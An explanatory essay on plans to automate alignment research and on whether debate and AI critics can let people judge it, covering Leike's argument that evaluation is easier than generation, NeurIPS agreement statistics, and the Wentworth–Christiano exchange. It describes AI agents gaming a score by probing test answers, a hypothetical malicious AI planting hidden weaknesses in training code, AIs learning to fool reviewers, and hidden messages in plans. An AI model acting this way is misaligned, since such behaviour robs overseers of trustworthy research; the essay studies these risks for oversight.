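# Using AI debate to judge AI-generated alignment research

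## What is the plan to automate alignment research, and where does debate come in?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It covers today's chatbots and coding agents as well as future systems more capable than people, which no one yet knows how to supervise. Since 2022, several researchers and companies have planned to have AI systems do most of this research while people judge the results. One proposed way to judge them is debate, in which two AIs argue for and against a claim and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner.

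The main reason for automating alignment research is speed. AI companies already use their models to develop better models, which can then speed up the next round. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried that this loop could accelerate sharply while safety work still depends on people, who are slower and scarcer than AIs. People will not finish that work in time unless there turns out to be little of it or companies deliberately hold back. Carlsmith wants companies to hold back, but he doubts that the world can manage a long pause, so he puts much of his hope in AIs doing alignment research as well. OpenAI expressed the same worry in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how far it has automated its own work, writing that it "cannot assume" alignment will keep pace.

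In the July 2023 podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described to the host, Daniel Filan, how automating alignment research would work in practice. AIs would take over one type of task across the whole team, then another, rather than replace researchers one by one, and people would concentrate on whatever remained. Some tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and Leike expected the industry to automate those anyway. Others are vaguer, such as deciding which experiments would improve the supervision of AI or what to do next after finishing a paper, and automating those was the alignment team's job.

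Leike wanted AIs to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AIs do a fraction *f* of the work and take up no human time, each researcher gets through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much, which is 100 times as much at 99% and 1,000 times as much at 99.9%. But checking the work takes human time. If a person needs one hour to check what would have taken them ten hours to produce, research can go at most ten times faster, however many AIs a company runs. Judging therefore has to be quick as well as accurate for the plan to work, and the obvious thing to try is having AIs help with it.

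### From a "minimal viable product" to Superalignment

Leike first proposed the plan in 2022. He had thought of alignment as a search for one complete solution, but the rise of large language models changed his mind. He suggested a more modest target, an alignment MVP, named after the software term "minimal viable product", which means the simplest version worth releasing. An alignment MVP is an AI aligned and capable enough to advance alignment research faster than humans can. People would use it to work out how to align its successor, then use that successor to work on the next system, and so on.

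By August 2022 this was company policy. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu planned to train AIs on human feedback, then to train AIs that help people evaluate, and finally to train AIs that do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing. The plan depends on their stated belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. They acknowledged that the least capable AI that could help might already be dangerous unless it was aligned first, in which case its help would come too late to be much use.

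Later that year Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that such a system should be easier to align than a general-purpose agent. It would not need an internet connection, a lasting memory or goals of its own. It would not have to compete on the market, so its developers could use safety measures that make it slower or more expensive. But he also saw a particular danger in a misaligned system doing this research, because it could gain power by shaping the next generation of AI. People would therefore have to scrutinise its output especially closely.

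Filan questioned whether the target is so modest, since an AI that is creative, plans well and understands misalignment deeply already sounds dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for it to solve. Leike thought that only experience would show which abilities arrive first, and that AIs could do much of the work as small, self-contained tasks that need no long-range goals. Filan found this hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of a field in which deciding what to do is a large part of the difficulty. Leike replied that people could chain the small tasks together, though this was more a hope than something he had shown.

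*Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team had until mid-2027 to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Its first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team planned to develop a training method for tasks that people struggle to evaluate and to search the resulting model for bad behaviour. It would then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them.

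The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, and one source said nobody had ever defined how to count the 20%. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly of a shortage of computing power when he resigned. This is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but hardly any about whether people can judge AI research, because the team ended before anyone had an automated alignment researcher whose work they could try to judge. Leike joined a team with much the same aim at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

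Carlsmith restated the plan in 2025 with a higher bar. His alignment MVP is an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argued that anyone who thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided should also expect them to be able to build an alignment MVP, since it is no harder to build and would then do much of the remaining work faster. He distinguished this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. An alignment MVP can still depend on human judges, as can, in principle, an AI researcher well beyond human ability. The ways to fail he listed included AIs sabotaging the research, too little time, and companies not committing enough chips and staff, which is what Kahn's sources described at OpenAI. He was most interested in the possibility that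 people would be unable to evaluate the work well enough.

### Where debate fits

Developers commonly train chatbots to behave well with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers the second model scores highly. As OpenAI pointed out in 2022, this method assumes people can tell good work from bad. People may miss flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and the chatbot may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

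Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI help to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. OpenAI's main direction in 2022 was one of these methods, recursive reward modelling, in which people give feedback with help from AIs trained in the same way. When OpenAI trained a model to summarise books, for instance, the model also wrote chapter summaries so that evaluators did not have to read the whole book. On another summarisation task, evaluators shown AI-written criticism found about 50% more flaws. A patient person could have evaluated the summaries in both tasks unaided, so these results are better evidence that AI help saves effort than that it lets people judge superhuman work.

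In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. The hope is that a false claim is hard to defend when a capable opponent is looking for its flaw. OpenAI mentioned debate in 2022 as another method of the same family. The Superalignment announcement referred only to scalable oversight in general, though Leike named debate when Filan asked him to define it. Debate can look very similar to recursive reward modelling. In one version of recursive reward modelling, one AI proposes a plan, another names its largest weakness, and a person decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters. Leike thought that recursive reward modelling, and "to some extent debate", depend on evaluation being easier than generation.

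Researchers at Google DeepMind and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and studies how to make it safe, have treated debate as a leading candidate for supervising AIs more capable than their judges. Debate has played a smaller part at OpenAI, and it is not OpenAI's plan for automated alignment research.

### Four things a judge might have to assess

"Judging alignment research" can mean several different jobs. One is checking an experimental result. If an automated researcher reports that a new training method makes a model lie less often on a standard test, a sceptical judge can have someone repeat the training and measure again.

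Now suppose the AI submits a project proposal asking for a month of computing time to try the method on a much larger model. The judge has to decide whether the experiment is well designed and whether it is a better use of the chips than the competing projects. Running the experiment would partly answer these questions, but only after the company has spent the money, and it wouldn't show what the rejected projects would have found.

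A research agenda is a programme of research together with the reasons for thinking it will solve a given problem. An alignment agenda might be to find measurable failures and train them away one after another, on the theory that this will eventually produce AIs that are safe at any level of ability. No single experiment tests that theory, and expert judgement is hard to rely on, since Leike observed that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

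Before it trains or releases its next system, a company also needs an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely that system is to be misaligned. This estimate could be badly wrong even if every experimental result behind it were correct, for example because nobody had thought to test for the failure that mattered. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that solving the alignment problem would include using evidence and arguments to convince the machine-learning and safety community that it had been solved. Even if a debate about whether a reported number is right went very well, that would not necessarily show that the same procedure works for an overall safety assessment.

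### How much of the research AIs do by late 2026

Automation has gone furthest on problems where measurements are enough to judge the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time, such as deception or flattery of the user. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and kept adjusting the method to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Across ten failures, the best methods reduced the problem while largely preserving the model's general ability, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

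That is real alignment research, and the agents seem not to need expert guidance on these tasks. But people had built the benchmarks beforehand. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) thinks designing such measures is often the hardest part of empirical research and will take longer to automate than running the experiments.

The broadest estimate covers all AI research and development at Anthropic, of which alignment is only a part. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share had been under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. On Anthropic's scale, leading means roughly that the AI completes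 most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. The figure is therefore Claude's estimate of its own contribution, and the rise since February is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

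AI agents already produce more work than people can review. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. These reviewers look for dangerous actions rather than bad research, but a company that wanted experts to read everything its AIs produced would face the same shortage of people.

In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR provided an outside check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and its tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Readers cannot retrace much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted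 most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and hopes the same system can do alignment research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated researcher was a few years away. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what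 the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI reported that people still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

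## Why would judging research be easier than producing it?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that judging work is easier than producing it in many areas of life, and probably in alignment research too. Researchers who switch from doing research to judging what AIs produce should therefore get more good research done per hour, even if the AIs are slightly worse researchers than they are. His evidence that judging is generally easier comes from formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research.

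### Puzzles, games, phones and jobs

The formal problems belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. A person who divides by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will find the answer, 83 × 97, on the twenty-third attempt. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The gap grows with larger numbers. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

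NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes problems no computer can solve quickly, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. If they are right, checking a solution is easier than finding one for a large class of problems.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to generalising from NP problems in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so NP cannot show how common such problems are or whether alignment research is one of them. Sport is a similarly biased example, because Leike pointed out that nobody would watch a game if they couldn't tell who was ahead, so popular games are bound to be easy to judge.

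His other everyday examples are less open to this objection. Comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Companies appraise their staff in much less time than the staff spend working. Leike thought these appraisals must contain some information, or companies without them would outcompete the rest. But he also gave the counterexample of nutritional supplements, where buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a product contains what is on the label, and low-quality products often flood the market.

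A phone buyer can also use the phone for a week, and a manager can see whether an employee's project worked. Leike called it an important open question how much easier evaluating work would be than producing it without this kind of feedback. In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave economic policy as a case where he did not know whether society has a good way to tell which policies are good. An alignment agenda for systems that don't exist yet seems closer to economic policy than to a smartphone.

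Leike acknowledged that his examples do not prove the principle holds for alignment research, though he thought they strongly suggested it does. Academic research is the example closest to alignment research, and the only one for which he gave numbers.

### How far two NeurIPS committees agreed

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling the committees. Leike estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take 12 hours in total, at three hours each. Despite the short review time, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For the top-rated papers, which get a talk or a "spotlight", Leike put the agreement at 94%, which he found incredibly high.

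These figures sound better than they are because the conference rejects most papers. Suppose it accepts a quarter of them and both committees choose at random. They will both accept a paper 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time and both reject it 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time. They will therefore agree on 62.5% of papers without reading any. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the committees covered:

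kappa = (0.77 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.39

The true kappa is slightly lower, about 0.35, because the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than submissions overall. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, report that the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, while the conference accepted 25.6% of all submissions. They suggest that authors may have behaved differently because they had two chances. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the higher scores.

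| Decision | Acceptance rate | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2021 (882 papers) | 22.7% | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.35 |
| Accept or reject, 2014 (166 papers) | 25% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| Talk or spotlight, 2021 (882 papers) | 3.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 |

The 94% agreement in Leike's figure is almost entirely due to chance. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or spotlight, the other chose 25, and they had only three in common. This is a problem for automated research, where people may want to pick the best few of a great many AI-written proposals. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference much more selective would make its decisions significantly more arbitrary.

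Leike also compared the committees favourably with the people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers, who agreed with each other 70–80% of the time. If those raters were choosing between two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa would be between 0.4 and 0.6, higher than the committees' kappa.

Still, the committees did much better than chance on ordinary acceptance. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had about a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% if the first had rejected it. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and excluding those disagreements lowers the rate from 23% of papers to 16%. In other cases, one committee found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a fuller analysis of the experiment,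 estimates that rerunning the review would change about half the list of accepted papers.

Even perfect agreement between the committees would not show that they were right. Reviewers with the same training may like the same fashionable ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Leike allowed for this by saying only that evaluation seems easier for the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

The comparison of hours also slightly overstates how much easier reviewing is, because much of the authors' 1,000 hours goes into running experiments, and reviewers usually take the reported results on trust. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with Leike's team at OpenAI, made the same comparison in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He said that a paper takes him months or years to write, but he can tell within a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good, "though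 perhaps longer to catch fraud".

### When checking is harder than producing

Leike himself gave some exceptions to the principle that judging is easier than producing. People can write their own signature more easily than they can tell whether a signature is theirs. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. When he mentioned such cases in his 2023 talk, he said the real question was whether the principle fails for anything of interest. An audience member added that digital signatures do follow the principle, since anyone can check one but only the holder of a secret key can easily produce it.

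Two of Leike's exceptions concern alignment research. The first is that a malicious AI could write training code that looks normal but plants a hidden weakness in the resulting model by manipulating the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know about this trick would miss it. The second is code that is too dangerous to run before it has been reviewed. Leike thought that rewriting such a program from scratch might be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw in it. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way.

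Checking can be slow even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it quickly, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A claim that some training method will keep much more capable AIs honest has the same problem, and the people relying on it may have to build those AIs before they have the evidence.

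Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Reading code line by line is tedious, but with a good set of tests anyone can check it quickly. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. For the best training tasks, everyone agrees on which solutions are good, and checking is fast, works on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely, and shows how much better one solution is than another.

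Conceptual alignment research often fails at the start because experts disagree about which solutions are good. If Wei is right, AIs will improve fastest at the research people can already check, and more slowly at the research people most need help judging.

### Would human research have the same problem?

Leike also made an argument that does not depend on finding enough examples. If evaluating alignment research were as hard as producing it, someone who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince anyone else, because checking the solution would take as much work as finding it. Every AI developer would have to solve the problem independently. In his 2023 talk, Leike described this as waiting for everyone to have the same ideas, which struck him as "kind of rough and also weird". If judging is that hard, it is a serious problem for alignment research by people as well as by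 AIs.

This is a good argument that evaluation is at least somewhat easier than generation. But evaluation could be ten times easier and still let through too many mistakes.

People also accept one another's research partly because they assume the authors ran the experiments they describe, didn't invent the results and would have mentioned any serious flaw they knew about. Without those assumptions, three hours would not be nearly enough for a review, as Aschenbrenner's remark about fraud suggests. A company that suspects its AI of secretly pursuing its own aims cannot assume any of this. So a proposal that would be easy enough to judge from a trusted colleague might be too hard to judge from the AI.

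An AI that is trying its best could cause trouble too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that undetected errors are likely to be a bigger problem in AI research than in human research. Training an AI to produce work that reviewers approve of will concentrate its remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. AIs are also likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, and may use arguments that people cannot follow. And since copies of a model share the same weights and training, they may all make the same mistake. These arguments don't measure the difference between human and AI research, but they show that the problem Leike described in human research need not be equally bad in AI research.

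### How accurate does the judge have to be?

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean two quite different things. The strong version is that people without AI help would accept almost no bad proposals. If that were true, a company could safely adopt whatever its reviewers approved.

This is a demanding standard because AIs can produce so many proposals. Suppose that only 1% of 10,000 proposals are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They will approve 90 good proposals and 990 bad ones, so only one in twelve approved proposals will be good. Reviewers this accurate would save a lot of time in finding ideas to test, but building the next AI system on their approval alone would be reckless.

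Leike defends the weak version, that people with AI help can judge research better than a similarly capable AI can produce it. In 2022 he wrote that if evaluation is easier, "assisted humans have an advantage over similarly smart AI generators". He did not expect people to judge everything, and wanted them to discard any work they could not evaluate rigorously. In 2023 he described the research that one round of AI help would make available as work with no flaws that people could confirm once an AI had pointed them out.

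He also made the more modest claim to Filan that people working alone would already speed up alignment research if they only evaluated it, but added that evaluation being easier than generation "doesn't mean it's easy". In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike said that evaluation is easier "in particular for alignment research". He expected an AI trained on people's verdicts to become a better researcher than one trained on examples of people's own research, and he expected help from other AIs to further raise the limit on how good it could become.

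Aschenbrenner thought that judging research being easier than producing it would get people only "some of the way". He pointed out that GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behaviour by GPT-4, even though it would only have to evaluate that behaviour. He expected AI helpers to be very useful when there is too much to read, such as a million lines of code. He was less hopeful about ideas the judge can't understand, such as quantum physics for someone who knows only Newtonian physics.

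The weak version needs AI helpers that find real flaws and people who can recognise them. Leike described an OpenAI experiment that tested both. The team trained a model to criticise code, using bugs that people had deliberately inserted, and it became much better at finding such bugs. The team then asked people to judge whether AI-written programs were correct, without running them. People who saw the criticism did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Finding more bugs is encouraging, but the plan depends on people judging better, and the experiment did not show that they did.

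Human judges may also need to know something about the subject. Leike told Filan about early tests in which people who couldn't program used AI help to look for problems in code. They "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". Even a capable, honest AI may be unable to say where a wrong argument fails.

### Leike's argument in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, alignment research had produced some direct evidence that judging is easier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.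 The researchers reported that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have.

That supports Leike, although it is the researchers' impression rather than a measurement, and the automatic score had already done much of the judging. The score was also easy to abuse. Some agents worked out the correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether their score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. The team disqualified the tricks it detected and checked the best methods on new data. One of those methods made no significant difference when the team tried it on a production-scale Claude model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that evaluation, which here includes designing sound experiments, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.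 This could happen even if evaluation is easier than generation, because once AIs can generate ideas with little human effort, evaluation will take up most of the remaining human time.

Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for their scores will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. They suggest also training the agents to make their work understandable.

In *Alignment is not solved*, written around the turn of 2026, Leike relies less than he used to on a general rule about evaluation and more on the specifics of the work he expects people to judge. He argues that alignment researchers will be able to read and understand the output of an AI researcher of roughly human ability because the work is in their own field. He also points to areas where researchers have already found ways to measure progress. But he calls automated alignment research a "hard fuzzy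 task", meaning roughly that it has no clear measure of success, and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite focusing on them for much of the year.

Leike doubts that AIs' lack of research taste will hold up automation much, because decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of his team's time. Time may be the wrong measure, though, because choosing an agenda might take only an afternoon, and a bad choice could waste all the work that follows. He also suggests letting AIs that lack good taste try many things and replicate the most interesting results several times. A reader objected beneath the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models may share the same bad judgement. Repeating an experiment would catch a lucky result, but it would not catch a mistake about what the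 experiment shows if every copy of the model makes it.

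## Does the argument survive when research is selected for looking good?

Most of Leike's examples involve people who were trying to do good work. But training an AI on a judge's approval rewards whatever persuades the judge, including fluent arguments with flaws the judge won't notice. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A judge who evaluates honest researchers' work well may do much worse with work from an AI trained for thousands of rounds to please that judge.

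*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a failure that doesn't require the AI to intend any deception, in which developers reward research that matches their own mistaken opinions and the AI learns to repeat them. The post accepts that grading research is easier than producing it, but warns that this advantage "might be small". It treats this as a concern to address rather than a reason to abandon the plan.

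### Counting the persuasive proposals

Wentworth raised the problem in 2022, in the comments on Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that rewarding strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He concluded that evaluation is not really easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty.

Another commenter put illustrative numbers on this. There are 2^10,000 possible texts of 10,000 bits, or roughly 200 English words. Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English. Suppose that 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 are correct and would lead to an aligned AI. Then a promising proposal picked at random has a one in 2^100 chance of being correct, or about one in 10^30.

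The commenter measured the gap in bits, where each bit of selection halves the number of candidates. The reviewer's approval narrows 2^1,000 texts to 2^200, which is 800 bits of selection. Narrowing these to the 2^100 correct proposals takes another 100 bits. More selection for appearance can't provide those bits, because all the remaining proposals already look good. They have to come from something that favours true proposals over merely convincing ones. The commenter thought such a source was plausible and gave honest human research as an example. People trying to find the truth come up with only a tiny fraction of the 2^200 promising ideas, and most of the ideas they find are correct.

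A longer review would help, but not enough on these numbers. When someone asked whether the promising proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher, the reply was that fewer would remain convincing the longer they were studied. There might be 2^300 that look convincing to the quick judgements in a training run, 2^200 after an expert has thought for a month, and 2^150 after five years. Even then, there would be 2^50 convincing proposals, about a million billion, for every correct one.

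Wentworth made the same argument without the numbers. He wrote that, among all possible ten-page documents, exponentially fewer look good and are good than only look good, because being good is an additional complicated requirement.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the inventors of debate as a way to supervise AI, replied that this would apply just as well to people. If the counting were decisive, almost everything a person wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad. He thought that was "kind of true and kind of not true". He suggested asking whether sociopathic humans, if people delegated the research to them, would find it easier to do the work or to fake it. He thought faking is obviously easier if the evaluation is short. If it is long and includes similarly well-informed critics pointing out holes, he thought doing good work rapidly becomes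 easier, though this depends on the kind of work.

Christiano is right that counting alone cannot settle the matter, because the number of possible bad proposals doesn't determine how often an author will write one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a critique of similar reasoning about AI risk, gives an example from machine learning. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, so someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new problems. But networks learn to add, because training finds some functions far more readily than others.

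That refutes the one-in-10^30 figure, but it doesn't show that training on approval will favour correct research. In the addition example, every training answer was correct. If a judge sometimes rewards wrong answers, training may produce those as readily as correct ones.

Wentworth also thought that people have an advantage over AIs. People can observe how they arrived at their own proposals, and careful writers can show that reasoning to others. A person finds it harder to fake a whole thought process than a conclusion. But an AI may think so differently from people that it can more easily invent a line of reasoning they can follow than actually reason that way.

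Christiano said that how well people can evaluate claims about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it. He thought it was obviously wrong to claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until evaluators are almost perfect. The exchange ended with Wentworth agreeing that this was a crux of their disagreement. Neither had evidence about how quickly judges improve with more time and better critics.

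Developers could avoid some of the problem by training AIs to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for approval. A commenter argued that imitation wouldn't select for fooling reviewers any more than human research already does, and could still speed up the field substantially. But imitation does less to make an AI better than the people it imitates, which is what Leike hoped training on verdicts would do.

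### How much would a critic have to help?

A smaller example shows when an imperfect judge is useful. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are sound. A judge accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, so half of the accepted proposals are sound. The developers then train the AI on the judge's approval, and it learns to make unsound proposals more convincing, until the judge accepts 90% of those too. Now only 10% of the accepted proposals are sound, which is no better than choosing at random. The developers then add a critic that points out flaws, and the judge accepts only 1% of the unsound proposals.

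| Situation | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, before training on approval | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Judge alone, after training on approval | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% |
| Judge with a critic | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |

Before anyone judges a proposal, the odds that it is sound are 1 to 9. Acceptance multiplies those odds by the ratio of the acceptance rate for sound proposals to the rate for unsound ones. With the critic, that ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the odds become 90 to 9, or 10 to 1.

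Christiano looks right in this example, since the critic helps enormously without being perfect. But the result depends on the AI getting one proposal in ten right. If it gets one in a hundred right, only 48% of the proposals accepted with the same critic and judge will be sound. If it gets one in 2^100 right, the judge must accept no more than about one in 10^30 unsound proposals, and Wentworth's claim that evaluators must be almost perfect is correct. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how often the AI will produce sound research before anyone filters it.

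A critic might also talk the judge out of sound proposals. If the judge accepted only 45% of them, half as many as before, the accepted list would still be 83% sound. Leike pointed out in the same discussion that letting few bad proposals through matters much more than catching every good one, because a company can use more computing power to generate more candidates. Generating more candidates works for research ideas but works less well for an overall safety assessment of the next system, where a company has one question to answer and can't replace it with an easier one.

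The 1% also has to hold as training continues. If developers keep training the AI on the verdicts of a judge who hears from the critic, they reward proposals that get past both the judge and the critic. A critic that performs well on proposals from before this training may do much worse on later ones, so measuring its performance once would not be enough. One commenter suggested debate as a remedy for Wentworth's problem, but called it an open question how well this would work and how quickly Goodhart's law would undermine it. The commenter thought that AIs might help enough with alignment before that happened.

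### Flaws that could be anywhere

Wentworth also doubts that checking is generally easier than generating, even when nobody has trained an AI to please a judge. His example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it halts.

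Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept just any program. If he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he received does, he would send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. A judge of alignment research could likewise reject work that is too obscure to check.

A commenter offered a better example than halting by reversing the factoring puzzle that supports Leike's position. Anyone can multiply two primes, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, checking is quick. The difficulty of checking a piece of work therefore depends on how much evidence comes with it, and a judge can require evidence.

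Some claims have no such short piece of evidence. An expert can show that a program has a security hole by demonstrating one attack, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every attack. Wentworth thought that checking is likely to be hard whenever a property must hold in all cases and an adversary may be looking for an exception. He considered it easier to write secure software than to verify that somebody else's is secure, because people writing their own can stick to methods they understand. Another commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if it contains none, that is hard to establish by reading the plan.

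Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while the defender has to look everywhere. But he argued that the original principle applies again to the search for flaws. Finding a security hole is extremely hard, while confirming one that someone has pointed out is quite easy in practice. He thought this was the comparison that matters for delegation, because people will have AIs to point out the holes. The case for debate depends on the same comparison.

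One reader was confused about how this process would end. An AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the cycle repeats until the AI reports nothing. People then have to decide whether that means the work is sound. The lack of a report is reassuring only if the AI would probably have found a remaining flaw and would have reported it. In the earlier example, this is the difference between a judge who accepts 1% of unsound proposals and one who accepts 90%.

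Wentworth argued that people would struggle to measure how many flaws are so hard to recognise that a judge would dismiss a correct explanation of them. People would mostly fail to notice that such flaws exist, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at jury trials, which he called notoriously unreliable, as a sign that a lawyer can correctly identify a problem and still fail to get an ordinary person to see it. A reader objected that juries might also go wrong because they misunderstand or ignore their instructions.

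Christiano thought there were better ways to find out. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and see whether difficult cases become common. They can also study questions whose answers eventually become known. For example, if Alice claims that a program is vulnerable and nobody can follow her explanation, she can prove her claim by attacking the program. He had looked at some entries in a contest for innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone explained it. He hadn't seen a case that required much time or expertise.

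This is encouraging evidence about software, but weaker evidence about a proposal to align an AI that does not exist yet, because nobody can settle a dispute over such a proposal by running the attack.

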